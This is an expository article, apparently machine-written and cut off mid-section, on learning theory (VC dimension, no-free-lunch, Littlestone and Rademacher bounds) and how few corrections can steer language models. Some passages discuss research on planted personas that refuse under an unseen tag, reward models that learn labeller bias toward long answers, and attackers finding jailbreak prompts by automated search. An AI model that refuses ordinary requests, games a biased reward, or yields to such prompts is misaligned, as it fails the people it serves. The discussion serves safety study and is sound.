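# Statistical Learnability and the Complexity-to-Data Ratio: When Finite Feedback Cannot Steer a High-Capacity Learner

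## What it means for feedback to constrain a learner

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to a limited sample of examples will also hold outside that sample. Its results relate the range of rules a learning system could end up with to the amount of data it has received. The complexity-to-data ratio is a measure of the system's capacity divided by the number of examples. When the ratio is high, a system can match every example it has seen and could still behave in very many ways on everything else.

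This matters for large language models because developers first train them on an enormous body of text, then correct them with labels, preferences or rewards that may number only in the hundreds or thousands. Whether so few corrections can determine how a model behaves depends on how one defines complexity and data, and different definitions can give opposite answers for the same model.

### A thousand inputs and a hundred labels

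Suppose a system reads ten yes/no facts about a request and then decides whether to help or decline. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. A complete behaviour is a table with one answer for each input, so there are 2^1024 such tables, roughly 1.8 × 10^308. The hypothesis class is the set of input-output functions the learner could end up with, and for now we assume it contains every such table. A feedback item is one unit of corrective data. In this example it is the right answer for one input, but it can also be a preference between two answers, a reward for one attempt, or a demonstration.

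Empirical risk is the learner's average error on the feedback sample, which anyone holding the sample can compute. True risk is the expected error on new cases from the same distribution, and computing it requires knowing the distribution and the right answers. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show how wide the gap can be using a predictor that stores the labels in its sample and answers "no" to everything else. Its empirical risk is zero whatever the sample, but in their example of telling tasty papayas from bad ones, its true risk is one half.

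Suppose the learner now receives 100 correct labels, each on a different input. The labels fix 100 entries of the table and leave 924 free, so 2^924 functions, about 1.4 × 10^278, remain in the version space, the set of functions in the hypothesis class that agree with all the feedback so far. On any unlabelled input, exactly half of those functions output yes and half output no, so a learner with no reason to favour one function over another can do no better than chance there. If all inputs are equally likely, its expected error is 924/1,024 × 1/2, or about 45 per cent, even though its empirical risk is zero. Getting the expected error below 5 per cent takes 922 labels, about nine-tenths of the table.

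A better algorithm does not avoid this in general. The no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David applies to any learning algorithm. In the version they set as an exercise, if there are at least k times as many possible inputs as labelled examples, then for some target function the algorithm's expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 1,024 inputs and 100 labelled examples, k can be 10, so the lower bound is 0.45. The proof pairs functions that differ only on a single unlabelled input. Both functions in a pair produce the same training data, so any prediction on that input is right for one and wrong for the other. The theorem shows that every algorithm has a bad target among the 2^1024 possible functions, but it does not show whether such targets occur in practice.

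A yes/no label removes every function that disagrees with it from the version space. If the functions split evenly on that input, either label removes half of them. If 90 per cent of them output yes, a "yes" removes only a tenth, while a "no" would remove nine-tenths but can't be relied on. So no label is guaranteed to remove more than half of the version space, and singling out one function among N takes at least log2 N labels in the worst case. In the 1,024-input class, every new label removes exactly half, which is the most any label can guarantee. But each label fixes only one entry of the table, and the surviving functions are as divided as before about every other unlabelled input.

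### Adding a preference among functions

Suppose the labels stay the same, but the learner can represent only functions whose answer depends on at most one of the ten facts. There are 22 such functions: ten copy a fact, ten reverse one, and two always give the same answer. The first label rules out 11 of them. Five well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right function, and after ten labels on randomly drawn inputs, the chance that any wrong function still fits the labels is below 2 per cent. The halving rule also gives a minimum number of labels for looser restrictions.

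| What the answer may depend on | Functions in the class | Minimum labels to single one out in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| At most one fact | 22 | 5 |
| At most two facts | 472 | 9 |
| At most three facts | 26,632 | 15 |
| All ten facts, in any way | 2^1024 | 1,024 |

Random labels are less efficient than these minimums, but not hopelessly so. Any two functions in the three-fact class disagree on at least an eighth of the inputs, so 100 random labels eliminate every wrong one more than 95 per cent of the time. The same number of labels left the unrestricted learner at 45 per cent error. (VC dimension extends this sort of counting to infinite classes.)

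All of this assumes that the right function is in the class. It also treats the restriction as absolute, which it need not be. The online AI textbook at artint.info contrasts limits on what a learner can represent with a preference bias, which means only that training produces some functions more often than others that fit equally well. Decision trees, for instance, can represent any yes/no function of yes/no inputs, but the usual training methods favour small trees. Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that learning requires some such bias.

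Feedback is statistically exhausted when the learner has fitted it completely but hypotheses that fit it equally well still differ in behaviour that matters. The 100 labels are exhausted for the unrestricted learner, and further passes over them will not help. They are very probably not exhausted for the three-fact learner, because only one function is left. Feedback is also not exhausted if the surviving functions differ only on inputs that never arise. A learner with exhausted feedback may still behave well, but only because its preference happens to favour the right function. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a case from robotics in which human demonstrations establish how much some features of a task matter but leave others underspecified, so the robot's estimates for the underspecified features can be misleading. It proposes asking people for preferences aimed at those features.

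In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether real neural networks have a preference strong enough to matter, using what is in effect a smaller version of the example. With seven-bit inputs, there are 128 inputs and 2^128 functions. They trained networks to zero error on 64 of the inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit. A learner that picked among these at random was no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did far better when the target was simple, meaning that its table of answers compresses well. When the researchers weakened the networks' bias towards simple functions by starting training from larger random weights, accuracy on simple targets dropped markedly. On very complex targets, networks with either starting point did poorly.

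I find no easy way around that comparison: capacity and data stayed fixed while the preference changed, and the error followed the preference.

The networks were tiny, but work on larger ones suggests the same. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible and that GPT-3, an early large language model, favoured number sequences that short expressions generate. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit is flipped.

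For any correction, then, one has to ask how much of the narrowing came from the data and how much from the learner.

### How developers correct a language model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining makes some behaviours far easier to reach than others, which is why PAC-Bayes bounds treat it as a prior. If we ignore this and only count the model's possible settings, steering it looks hopeless. A model with a billion weights stored at 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000,000 settings, and halving that number a few hundred times barely reduces the exponent.

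Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token prediction on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, and it can work with few of them. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a one-billion-parameter model two personas using 1,500 transcripts built from 375 multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt carries the tag A and refuses when it carries the tag B; "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model adopted each persona about half the time.

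In preference training, people choose which of two answers they like better. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model, so the feedback has to constrain both models.

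Where a program or an answer key can check the result, developers can drop the reward model. The language model makes an attempt, the checker marks it right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. The reward covers the whole attempt and does not show which steps made it succeed.

Any of these methods can change all the weights or only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Using an adapter shrinks the set of corrections that training can reach, but not the set of behaviours already in the model.

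### Too few items, missing cases and wrong items

Corrections fail for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest reason is having too few labels. Eight labels can form only 256 patterns of answers, so on average more than 100 of the 26,632 three-fact functions share each pattern. Adding more labels of the same kind will fix that.

More labels of the same kind do not constrain a learner on inputs that the feedback never covers. Suppose the right rule in the 1,024-input example is "follow fact 3, unless facts 4 to 10 are all yes, and then do the opposite". The exception covers eight inputs. There is a 46 per cent chance that 100 random labels miss all eight, and a learner that settles on "follow fact 3" then has a true risk of only 0.8 per cent but is wrong every time the exception applies. If the source of labels never produces those eight inputs, even a million labels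 will not determine what the learner does on them.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version by training their two-persona model with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with tag A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under tag A but fell from 0.40 to zero on identical questions under tag B, because training had selected Alice and no item penalised her refusals under that tag. Since the researchers planted the personas, the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises naturally. Their analysis of an idealised mixture applies more generally to exhausted feedback. When several policies tie for the highest reward, those with more weight at the start pull further ahead, so the starting model determines which of them training favours.

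A held-out test can miss the gap if it omits the same cases as the training set. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports training a two-billion-parameter model under six agent interfaces, the software through which a model observes and acts. Under each interface, the model's action scores moved towards the optimum for that interface by 69 to 90 per cent, and by as much on held-out tasks as on training tasks. But the preferences it learned were specific to the interface it had trained in.

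Wrong labels do a different kind of damage, which depends on the learner. In the 22-function class, one false label eliminates the right function, and a few can eliminate every function; version spaces easily collapse to the empty set (artint.info). The unrestricted class never collapses, because it can store the false label as one more table entry. Its empirical risk stays at zero, so the error goes unnoticed. A learner with a soft preference among functions can do better than either. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned functions of a few bits almost perfectly even when some labels were wrong.

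The same preference for simplicity can hurt a learner when its inputs contain errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped random input bits in the training data and left the labels correct. Transformers still recovered some special functions, such as majority votes over an odd number of bits. They typically failed to recover randomly chosen functions of a few bits, although their accuracy on held-out noisy data was close to the best possible. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often simpler than the true function, and the transformers' bias towards simplicity kept them at the simpler predictor.

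Consistent errors by the people giving feedback are even harder to fix by collecting more feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learns to predict preference from an answer's length. If the labellers do favour longer answers over correct ones, more comparisons from them make the reward model better at predicting their preferences but no better at identifying correct answers.

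## VC dimension and the number of labels a hypothesis class requires

The halving rule gives the fewest labels that could single out one function. A developer usually needs to know instead how many randomly drawn labels are enough to trust that a low error on the sample means a low error on new cases. That number has to allow for wrong labels and for a class that may not contain the right function.

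### Counting a finite class

A single hypothesis, chosen before anyone collects the labels, is either right or wrong on each label. Its empirical risk is therefore an average of n independent zeros and ones, and its true risk is the expected value of that average. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the two differ by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 185 labels and ε = 0.1, this bound is just under 5 per cent.

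The hypothesis that comes out of training is a different matter, because training picked it for doing well on the same labels. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and that person has no gift for tossing heads. To rule out this kind of luck, empirical and true risk must be close for every hypothesis in the class at once, a property known as uniform convergence. The chance that at least one hypothesis in a class H has a misleading sample is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives

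n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many labels, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class, including the one training picks, has a gap below ε. The derivation assumes that the labels are independent draws from the distribution the model will face and that the class was fixed in advance. It does not assume that the labels are correct, so the risk measures disagreement with whoever supplied them.

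The number of labels required grows only logarithmically with the size of the class. At ε = 0.1, each extra bit needed to specify a hypothesis adds about 35 labels. For the 26,632 three-fact functions and δ = 0.05, the total is 694 labels.

A language model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each has 128 billion bits of weights, and therefore 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8.87 × 10^10, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 4.4 trillion labels for a gap of 0.1. The choice of δ does not visibly change this result. With 100,000 labels, the smallest gap that the formula can guarantee is about 666. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound is vacuous and would hold even for a model that was wrong on every new case.

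Fewer labels are enough if some hypothesis in the class is perfect and the learner fits every label. A hypothesis with true risk above ε then fits all n random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and summing over hypotheses as before shows that ln(|H|/δ)/ε labels suffice. This lowers the requirement for the three-fact class from 694 labels to 132, but the 8-billion-weight model still needs about 890 billion.

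This overcounts, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and many functions that differ elsewhere agree on every input in the sample. The formula is also useless for a class with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines in a plane. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by counting the patterns of answers a class can produce on a sample instead of counting its hypotheses.

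### Shattering and Sauer's lemma

A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. If there is no largest set, d is infinite.

In the class of intervals on a line, each hypothesis answers yes inside its interval and no outside. Intervals shatter any two points, since an interval can contain both, either one, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension d is 2.

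In the class of half-planes, each hypothesis labels points yes on one side of a straight line and no on the other. Half-planes can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on a common line, but no set of four points can be labelled in all sixteen ways. If one of the four points lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension d is therefore 3.

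The class of 22 functions that depend on at most one fact has VC dimension 4, because they produce all 16 possible patterns on some set of four inputs, but five inputs would require 32 functions. In general, the VC dimension d of a finite class H is at most log2 |H|. The unrestricted class on 1,024 inputs has d = 1,024.

The VC dimension d can exceed the number of adjustable parameters. The hypotheses "answer yes when sin(θx) is positive" have one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which any labeling can be matched by choosing a θ that makes the wave oscillate quickly enough.

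Sauer's lemma turns the size of the largest shattered set into a count of patterns. If a class has VC dimension d, then on any m inputs it produces at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

different labellings, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from m. For m ≥ d, this is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. On 100 points there are about 1.3 × 10^30 conceivable labellings. Intervals produce 5,051 of them, exactly the limit in the lemma, and half-planes can produce no more than 166,751.

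Any collection of K labellings of m inputs shatters at least K subsets of those inputs, counting the empty subset. Splitting the collection by the label on the last input gives two parts, and by induction each part shatters at least as many subsets of the remaining inputs as it has members. A subset that both parts shatter counts twice, because the whole collection shatters it with and without the last input. If the class shatters no subset with more than d members, then K cannot exceed the number of subsets with at most d members, which grows only as fast as m^d.

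The number of distinguishable hypotheses can double with each input added, up to d inputs. Beyond d, each new input multiplies the number by a smaller and smaller factor.

To use this count in place of |H|, the proof replaces the true risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size and compares that with the error on the actual sample. Then only the labellings of those 2n inputs matter, and the logarithm of their number is at most d ln(2en/d). This logarithm grows like d ln n, while the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality grows in proportion to n, so the exponent is larger once there are enough labels.

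Such bounds are often loose in practice. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture notes, gives an explicit version for a learner that picks the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. For half-planes, it takes a little over 10,000 labels to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error within 0.1 of the best half-plane. The bound has to cover every distribution of points and labels, including ones nobody will meet. (Rademacher complexity tightens it by measuring capacity on the actual sample.)

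### The fundamental theorem and its rates

An algorithm PAC-learns a class if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of labels after which its error exceeds the lowest error in the class by more than ε with probability at most δ. That number must be the same for every distribution. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class has zero error, while in the agnostic case there may be no such hypothesis.

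The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it, concerns yes/no hypotheses scored by their error rate. It shows that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The class has a finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for it.
- Picking any hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk PAC-learns it.
- Some algorithm PAC-learns it.

Because of the last condition, the theorem limits every learning algorithm. If the VC dimension d is infinite, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense.

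The number of labels needed is of order (d + log 1/δ)/ε in the realizable case and (d + log 1/δ)/ε² in the agnostic case. When a perfect hypothesis exists, the learner can reject any hypothesis that makes a single mistake, and one with error ε makes a mistake about once every 1/ε labels. Without a perfect hypothesis, the learner may have to distinguish two hypotheses whose errors differ by only ε, such as 30 and 31 per cent. The error measured on n labels fluctuates by about 1/√n, so distinguishing them takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Halving ε therefore doubles the number of labels needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case.

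The realizable rate took decades to settle. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989) proved that any learner that fits all its labels needs at most order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε of them, which left the upper bound a factor of log(1/ε) above the lower bound. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. That algorithm has had little practical use, partly because it needs so many subsamples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a textbook method that votes among classifiers trained on random resamples, reaches the same rate.

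The matching lower bound matters more for corrections because a better training algorithm can't get around it in the worst case. Hanneke cites a result that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) labels for some distribution, when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. The proof in Sutherland's notes puts most of the probability on one input and spreads the rest over d − 1 others. Most labels then repeat information the learner already has, and too few cover the other inputs.

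If complexity means the VC dimension d, the complexity-to-data ratio is d/n, where n is the number of labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case excess error is proportional to d/n in the realizable case and to √(d/n) in the agnostic case.

### The VC dimension of neural networks

Most results on networks concern the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that a feed-forward ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension d at most of order WL log W. They also constructed networks for which d is at least of order WL log(W/L). The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of weights, and it grows with depth.

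The lower bound uses a network that shatters a grid of n × m inputs by storing m labels as the binary digits of each of n weights. The first layer selects the right weight, and later layers read off its digits, several at a time. This requires very high-precision weights. A 16-bit weight has only 16 digits, so a network of W such weights has a VC dimension of at most 16W, whatever its depth. For 8 billion weights, that limit is 128 billion, whereas WL log2 W, with 32 layers and a constant of one, would give over 8 trillion.

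The theorem applies to units that pass a weighted sum through a piecewise-polynomial function, so it does not cover transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a text, multiplies quantities computed from the input and normally passes the results through the softmax, which uses exponentials.

Two recent papers fill part of the gap. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) replaces softmax with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. Once the ranking of positions and the on/off pattern of the ReLUs are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, so the earlier counting argument extends to this case. The method does not carry over to softmax. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tools from real geometry to obtain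 an upper bound for softmax that grows with the fourth power of the input length, T.

| Network | Lower bound on the largest VC dimension | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward ReLU (Bartlett and colleagues) | order WL log(W/L) | order WL log W |
| Hard-attention transformer (Yang and colleagues) | order WL log(TW/L) | order WL log(TW) |
| Softmax transformer with real-valued weights (Dooley and colleagues) | order T | order T⁴, times a constant that depends on the transformer |
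| Any fixed architecture with 16-bit weights | depends on the architecture | 16W |

The softmax result matters mainly because it is finite, which means that even a transformer with unlimited precision is PAC-learnable at any fixed input length. It is of little use for deciding how many labels to collect. For n labels and inputs of T tokens, the error bound that Dooley and colleagues derive is of order T²/√n, ignoring logarithms. With inputs of 1,000 tokens and a constant of one, the bound falls below 1 only after a trillion labels. Their proof also leaves out rounding, which real hardware does constantly. They argue that transformers do not depend on rounding, since developers routinely convert trained models to lower precision without much loss. The 16W limit holds even with rounding, because it only counts the possible settings of the weights.

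Yang and colleagues show that richer feedback, such as demonstrations that spell out every reasoning step, does not help much in the worst case. With hard attention, learning from complete reasoning traces still takes on the order of WL log((T + T′)W/L)/ε demonstrations, where T′ is the length of the trace. In part of their proof, the model writes out intermediate steps that are identical under every possible labelling, so only the last token carries any information about the target. Real reasoning traces are presumably more informative.

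### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these dimensions are in the billions or higher, while correction sets contain fewer than a billion labels. The no-free-lunch theorem for the 1,024-input example compared the number of labels with the number of possible inputs, whereas Sutherland's version compares it with the VC dimension d. If the number of labels m is at most d/2, then for every learning algorithm there is a target in the class and an input distribution for which the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

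The proof takes 2m inputs that the class shatters and makes them equally likely. It then chooses the target by tossing a fair coin for each input's label, which is allowed because the class contains a hypothesis for every possible labeling of these inputs. The training data includes at most m of the 2m inputs, so a randomly drawn test input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The label of an unseen input is independent of the training data, so any prediction for it is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over targets, the expected error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and at least one target must have an expected error that large.

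For that target, the learner's expected accuracy is at most 3/4. If its accuracy were at least 7/8 with probability p, its expected accuracy would be at least 7p/8, so p is at most 6/7. The learner's error therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

With 100,000 labels, the theorem applies to every class whose VC dimension is 200,000 or more. That many labels may still be enough to steer a large network, because the theorem shows only that each learner has some target it learns badly from 100,000 labels, and the developer's target may be a different one. Sutherland points out that a trivial rule, such as replying "banana please" to everything, is easy to learn whatever else the class contains.

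The experiment by Mingard and colleagues used 64 labels and a class of VC dimension 128, which is exactly at the boundary of the theorem's condition. Their networks' performance depended on how simple the target was. The finite-class bound cannot reflect this because it gives the same loose limit on the gap, 0.85, for every target.

A vacuous upper bound does not prove that learning fails. "The generalisation gap is at most 666" is true even of a model that generalises perfectly. Showing that a model will fail requires a lower bound, and the lower bounds here concern the worst target in the class. VC theory therefore does not predict whether learning will succeed for a developer with 100,000 labels and an ordinary target.

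The VC dimension does not reflect the content of the hypotheses or the target. If we take any class and any fixed yes/no function f, and reverse every hypothesis's answer on the inputs where f is "no", the new class has the same VC dimension, even if all its members are now absurd. Sutherland uses this to show that the theory does not describe how simple a hypothesis is, only how much the members of a class resemble one another, so a preference for simple functions has to be introduced some other way.

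### Corrections that arrive one at a time

So far, the labeled cases have been a random sample of those the learner will meet. With a deployed system, someone may instead supply the right answer after each of the system's answers, and the next case may depend on what the system just did. Online learning theory drops the assumption of random sampling and counts the mistakes a learner makes on the worst possible sequence of cases.

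If the class is finite and contains the right function, the learner can predict each label by a majority vote of the version space. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the version space, because at least half voted for the wrong answer. This method, called the halving algorithm, therefore makes at most log2 |H| mistakes, however long the sequence is and whoever chooses it. The bound is 14 mistakes for the three-fact class and 128 billion for the 8-billion-weight model.

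The best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes can be lower. It depends on a tree in which each node is an input and the correct answer, yes or no, determines the next input. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path of answers from top to bottom agrees with some hypothesis in the class. An adversary can walk down this tree, declare each prediction wrong, and force one mistake per level.

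A learner that follows the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension of its hypothesis class. For each possible answer, the algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that would survive, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have the full dimension, because joining their trees under the current input would make a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

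Thresholds on a line show how far this can differ from the VC dimension. A threshold hypothesis answers yes to every number at or above some cut-off. Thresholds can label a single point either way, but they can never answer yes to the smaller of two points and no to the larger, so d = 1. A learner that takes the smallest number labelled yes as its cut-off needs only 59 labels on randomly drawn points to have an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

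An adversary can keep the same learner wrong forever. It asks about 1/2, declares the prediction wrong, and then asks about the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off. After any number of rounds, some interval of possible cut-offs remains, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. (A learner that can choose its own questions can use the same bisection to its advantage.)

A computer can represent only finitely many cut-offs, so the number of mistakes is also finite. With 65,536 possible cut-offs, the adversary can force up to 16 mistakes. Even so, a small VC dimension protects a learner only when new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Users who search for inputs on which a model fails are more like the adversary.

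### Does the hardness of Littlestone dimension make alignment unpredictable?

*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies this theory to language models that must refuse or safely answer restricted requests. It treats each possible response as a hypothesis that labels every token by whether the response contains it. A finite table lists the safe responses. As the model generates text, it predicts whether each candidate token belongs to the right safe response, and it can be forced to make at least as many mistakes as the table's Littlestone dimension.

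Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every such table to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make on a restricted request. They see a benefit in this, which they call safety symmetry, because attackers who can only write prompts and do not know the safe responses cannot predictably break the model's alignment either.

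The theorem rules out an efficient method that works on every table, but it leaves open whether the table for a given model is a hard one. It therefore does not support that conclusion. Manurangsi and Rubinstein build their hard tables from a constraint problem on graphs. Spelda and Stritecky identify those constraints with a model's safety guardrails, but they offer no evidence that safety training produces tables of this kind. This is the same mistake as reading the no-free-lunch theorem as a claim about the particular target one wants to learn. Sutherland also finds it in another paper, which argued from a worst-case hardness theorem that human-like AI is out of reach.

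Even when the best possible mistake bound for a table is hard to compute, the halving algorithm gives a useful one. It runs in polynomial time when the table is written out, and it makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses. With a million safe responses, that is at most 19 mistakes, though the best possible bound may be lower.

The mistake bound is also the wrong quantity for predicting what a trained model will do. After training, the hypothesis is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without a union bound over the class. The 185 test cases from the start of this section are enough to estimate its error rate to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the model's size or the Littlestone dimension of its class. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 18,400 cases.

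Spelda and Stritecky tested the idea with a handful of single prompts. Their "restricted request" was a question about what follows from the hardness of Littlestone dimension, and the safe answer was a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper. With the paper attached, GPT-4o began its answer with that sentence, and three other models also produced it. Without the paper, GPT-4o still gave an acceptable answer. A misleading hint in the prompt was enough to make GPT-4o answer incorrectly. All of these results can be explained without a hardness result.

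Their figures for the mistake bound come from token counts, 13 for the target sentence and 54 for one of the completions, and are not Littlestone dimensions of any table they wrote down. A class with Littlestone dimension 54 must contain at least 2^54 hypotheses, about 1.8 × 10^16 responses.

The supposed protection against attackers is weaker still. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can find it without knowing how many mistakes the model could be forced to make or reconstructing the list of safe responses. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated searches that find such prompts. Random testing does not rule out this danger, because an estimated error rate holds only for the distribution from which the test cases were drawn.

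## Rademacher complexity and models that can fit any labels

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual sample of inputs. Fix the sample, toss a fair coin for each input to give it a label of +1 or −1, and find the hypothesis that best matches the tosses. The average match over all possible tosses is the empirical Rademacher complexity,

R̂(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

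where σᵢ is the toss for input xᵢ and h(xᵢ) is the hypothesis's output. If outputs are also +1 or −1, a hypothesis that gets a fraction e of the random labels wrong scores 1 − 2e. A class with only one hypothesis has complexity 0, because that hypothesis agrees with a fair coin half the time on average. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity 1.

For such yes/no hypotheses, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

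true risk ≤ empirical risk + R̂(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The coin tosses come from the proof, which again compares the sample with an imaginary second sample. Swapping an item between the two samples doesn't change their distribution, so a coin toss can decide each swap. The difference between the two error rates then becomes a sum with random signs, which can be large only if some hypothesis matches random signs well.

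### A bound that ignores the number of parameters

Suppose each hypothesis scores an input as w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most R. The w that best matches the random signs σᵢ has length B and points along Σσᵢxᵢ, which gives an average match of (B/n)|Σσᵢxᵢ|. The cross terms cancel on average because the signs are random, so the expected squared length of the sum is Σ|xᵢ|², which is at most nR². The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most BR/√n.

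With B = 10, R = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1, whether w has ten components or ten billion. Without the limit on the length of w, the VC dimension of the same linear classifiers equals the number of components.

An item's margin is its score multiplied by its correct label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training items with margin below γ, plus 2BR/(γ√n), plus the confidence term. With the numbers above, if every training item has a margin of at least 1, the error rate is at most about 24 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

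Allowing longer weight vectors removes the guarantee. Suppose the 10,000 inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then for any labels yᵢ, the vector w = Σyᵢxᵢ fits every item with margin 1, and its length is √10,000 = 100. Allowing B = 100 raises BR/√n to 1, the value for a class that can fit every labelling, so the bound is vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real image classifiers can fit any labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class, and trained several networks without changing the training settings. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained without the usual random cropping of images or penalty on large weights.

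| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was necessarily at chance. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

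Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1 on the corresponding yes/no problems. They did not average over many sets of random labels, but one set is strong evidence because changing one toss moves the best match by at most 2/n. A complexity near 1 also cannot explain the third column, where accuracy on real images ranges from 51 to 86 per cent even though all four networks fit random labels about equally well.

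In the experiment, the ordinary training procedure reached functions that fit random labels. A network can represent many functions that training never reaches, but simply excluding those does not leave a class too small to fit random labels. Cropping and the weight penalty do not explain the network's generalization either, since Inception's test accuracy was 89.05 per cent with both and only about three points lower without them.

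*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains how noisy labels also limit how tight generalisation bounds can be for classifiers that interpolate, meaning they fit the training sample with zero error. If the best possible classifier would disagree with 10 per cent of new labels, any interpolating classifier has a generalisation gap of at least 0.1, however much data there is. A bound on the gap therefore cannot shrink to zero, even for a classifier that predicts as well as possible.

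### Double descent in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how well the interpolating function found by training will predict new labels. Each label y is w*·x plus random noise, where w* is the true weight vector, and the learner minimises the squared error on n labels.

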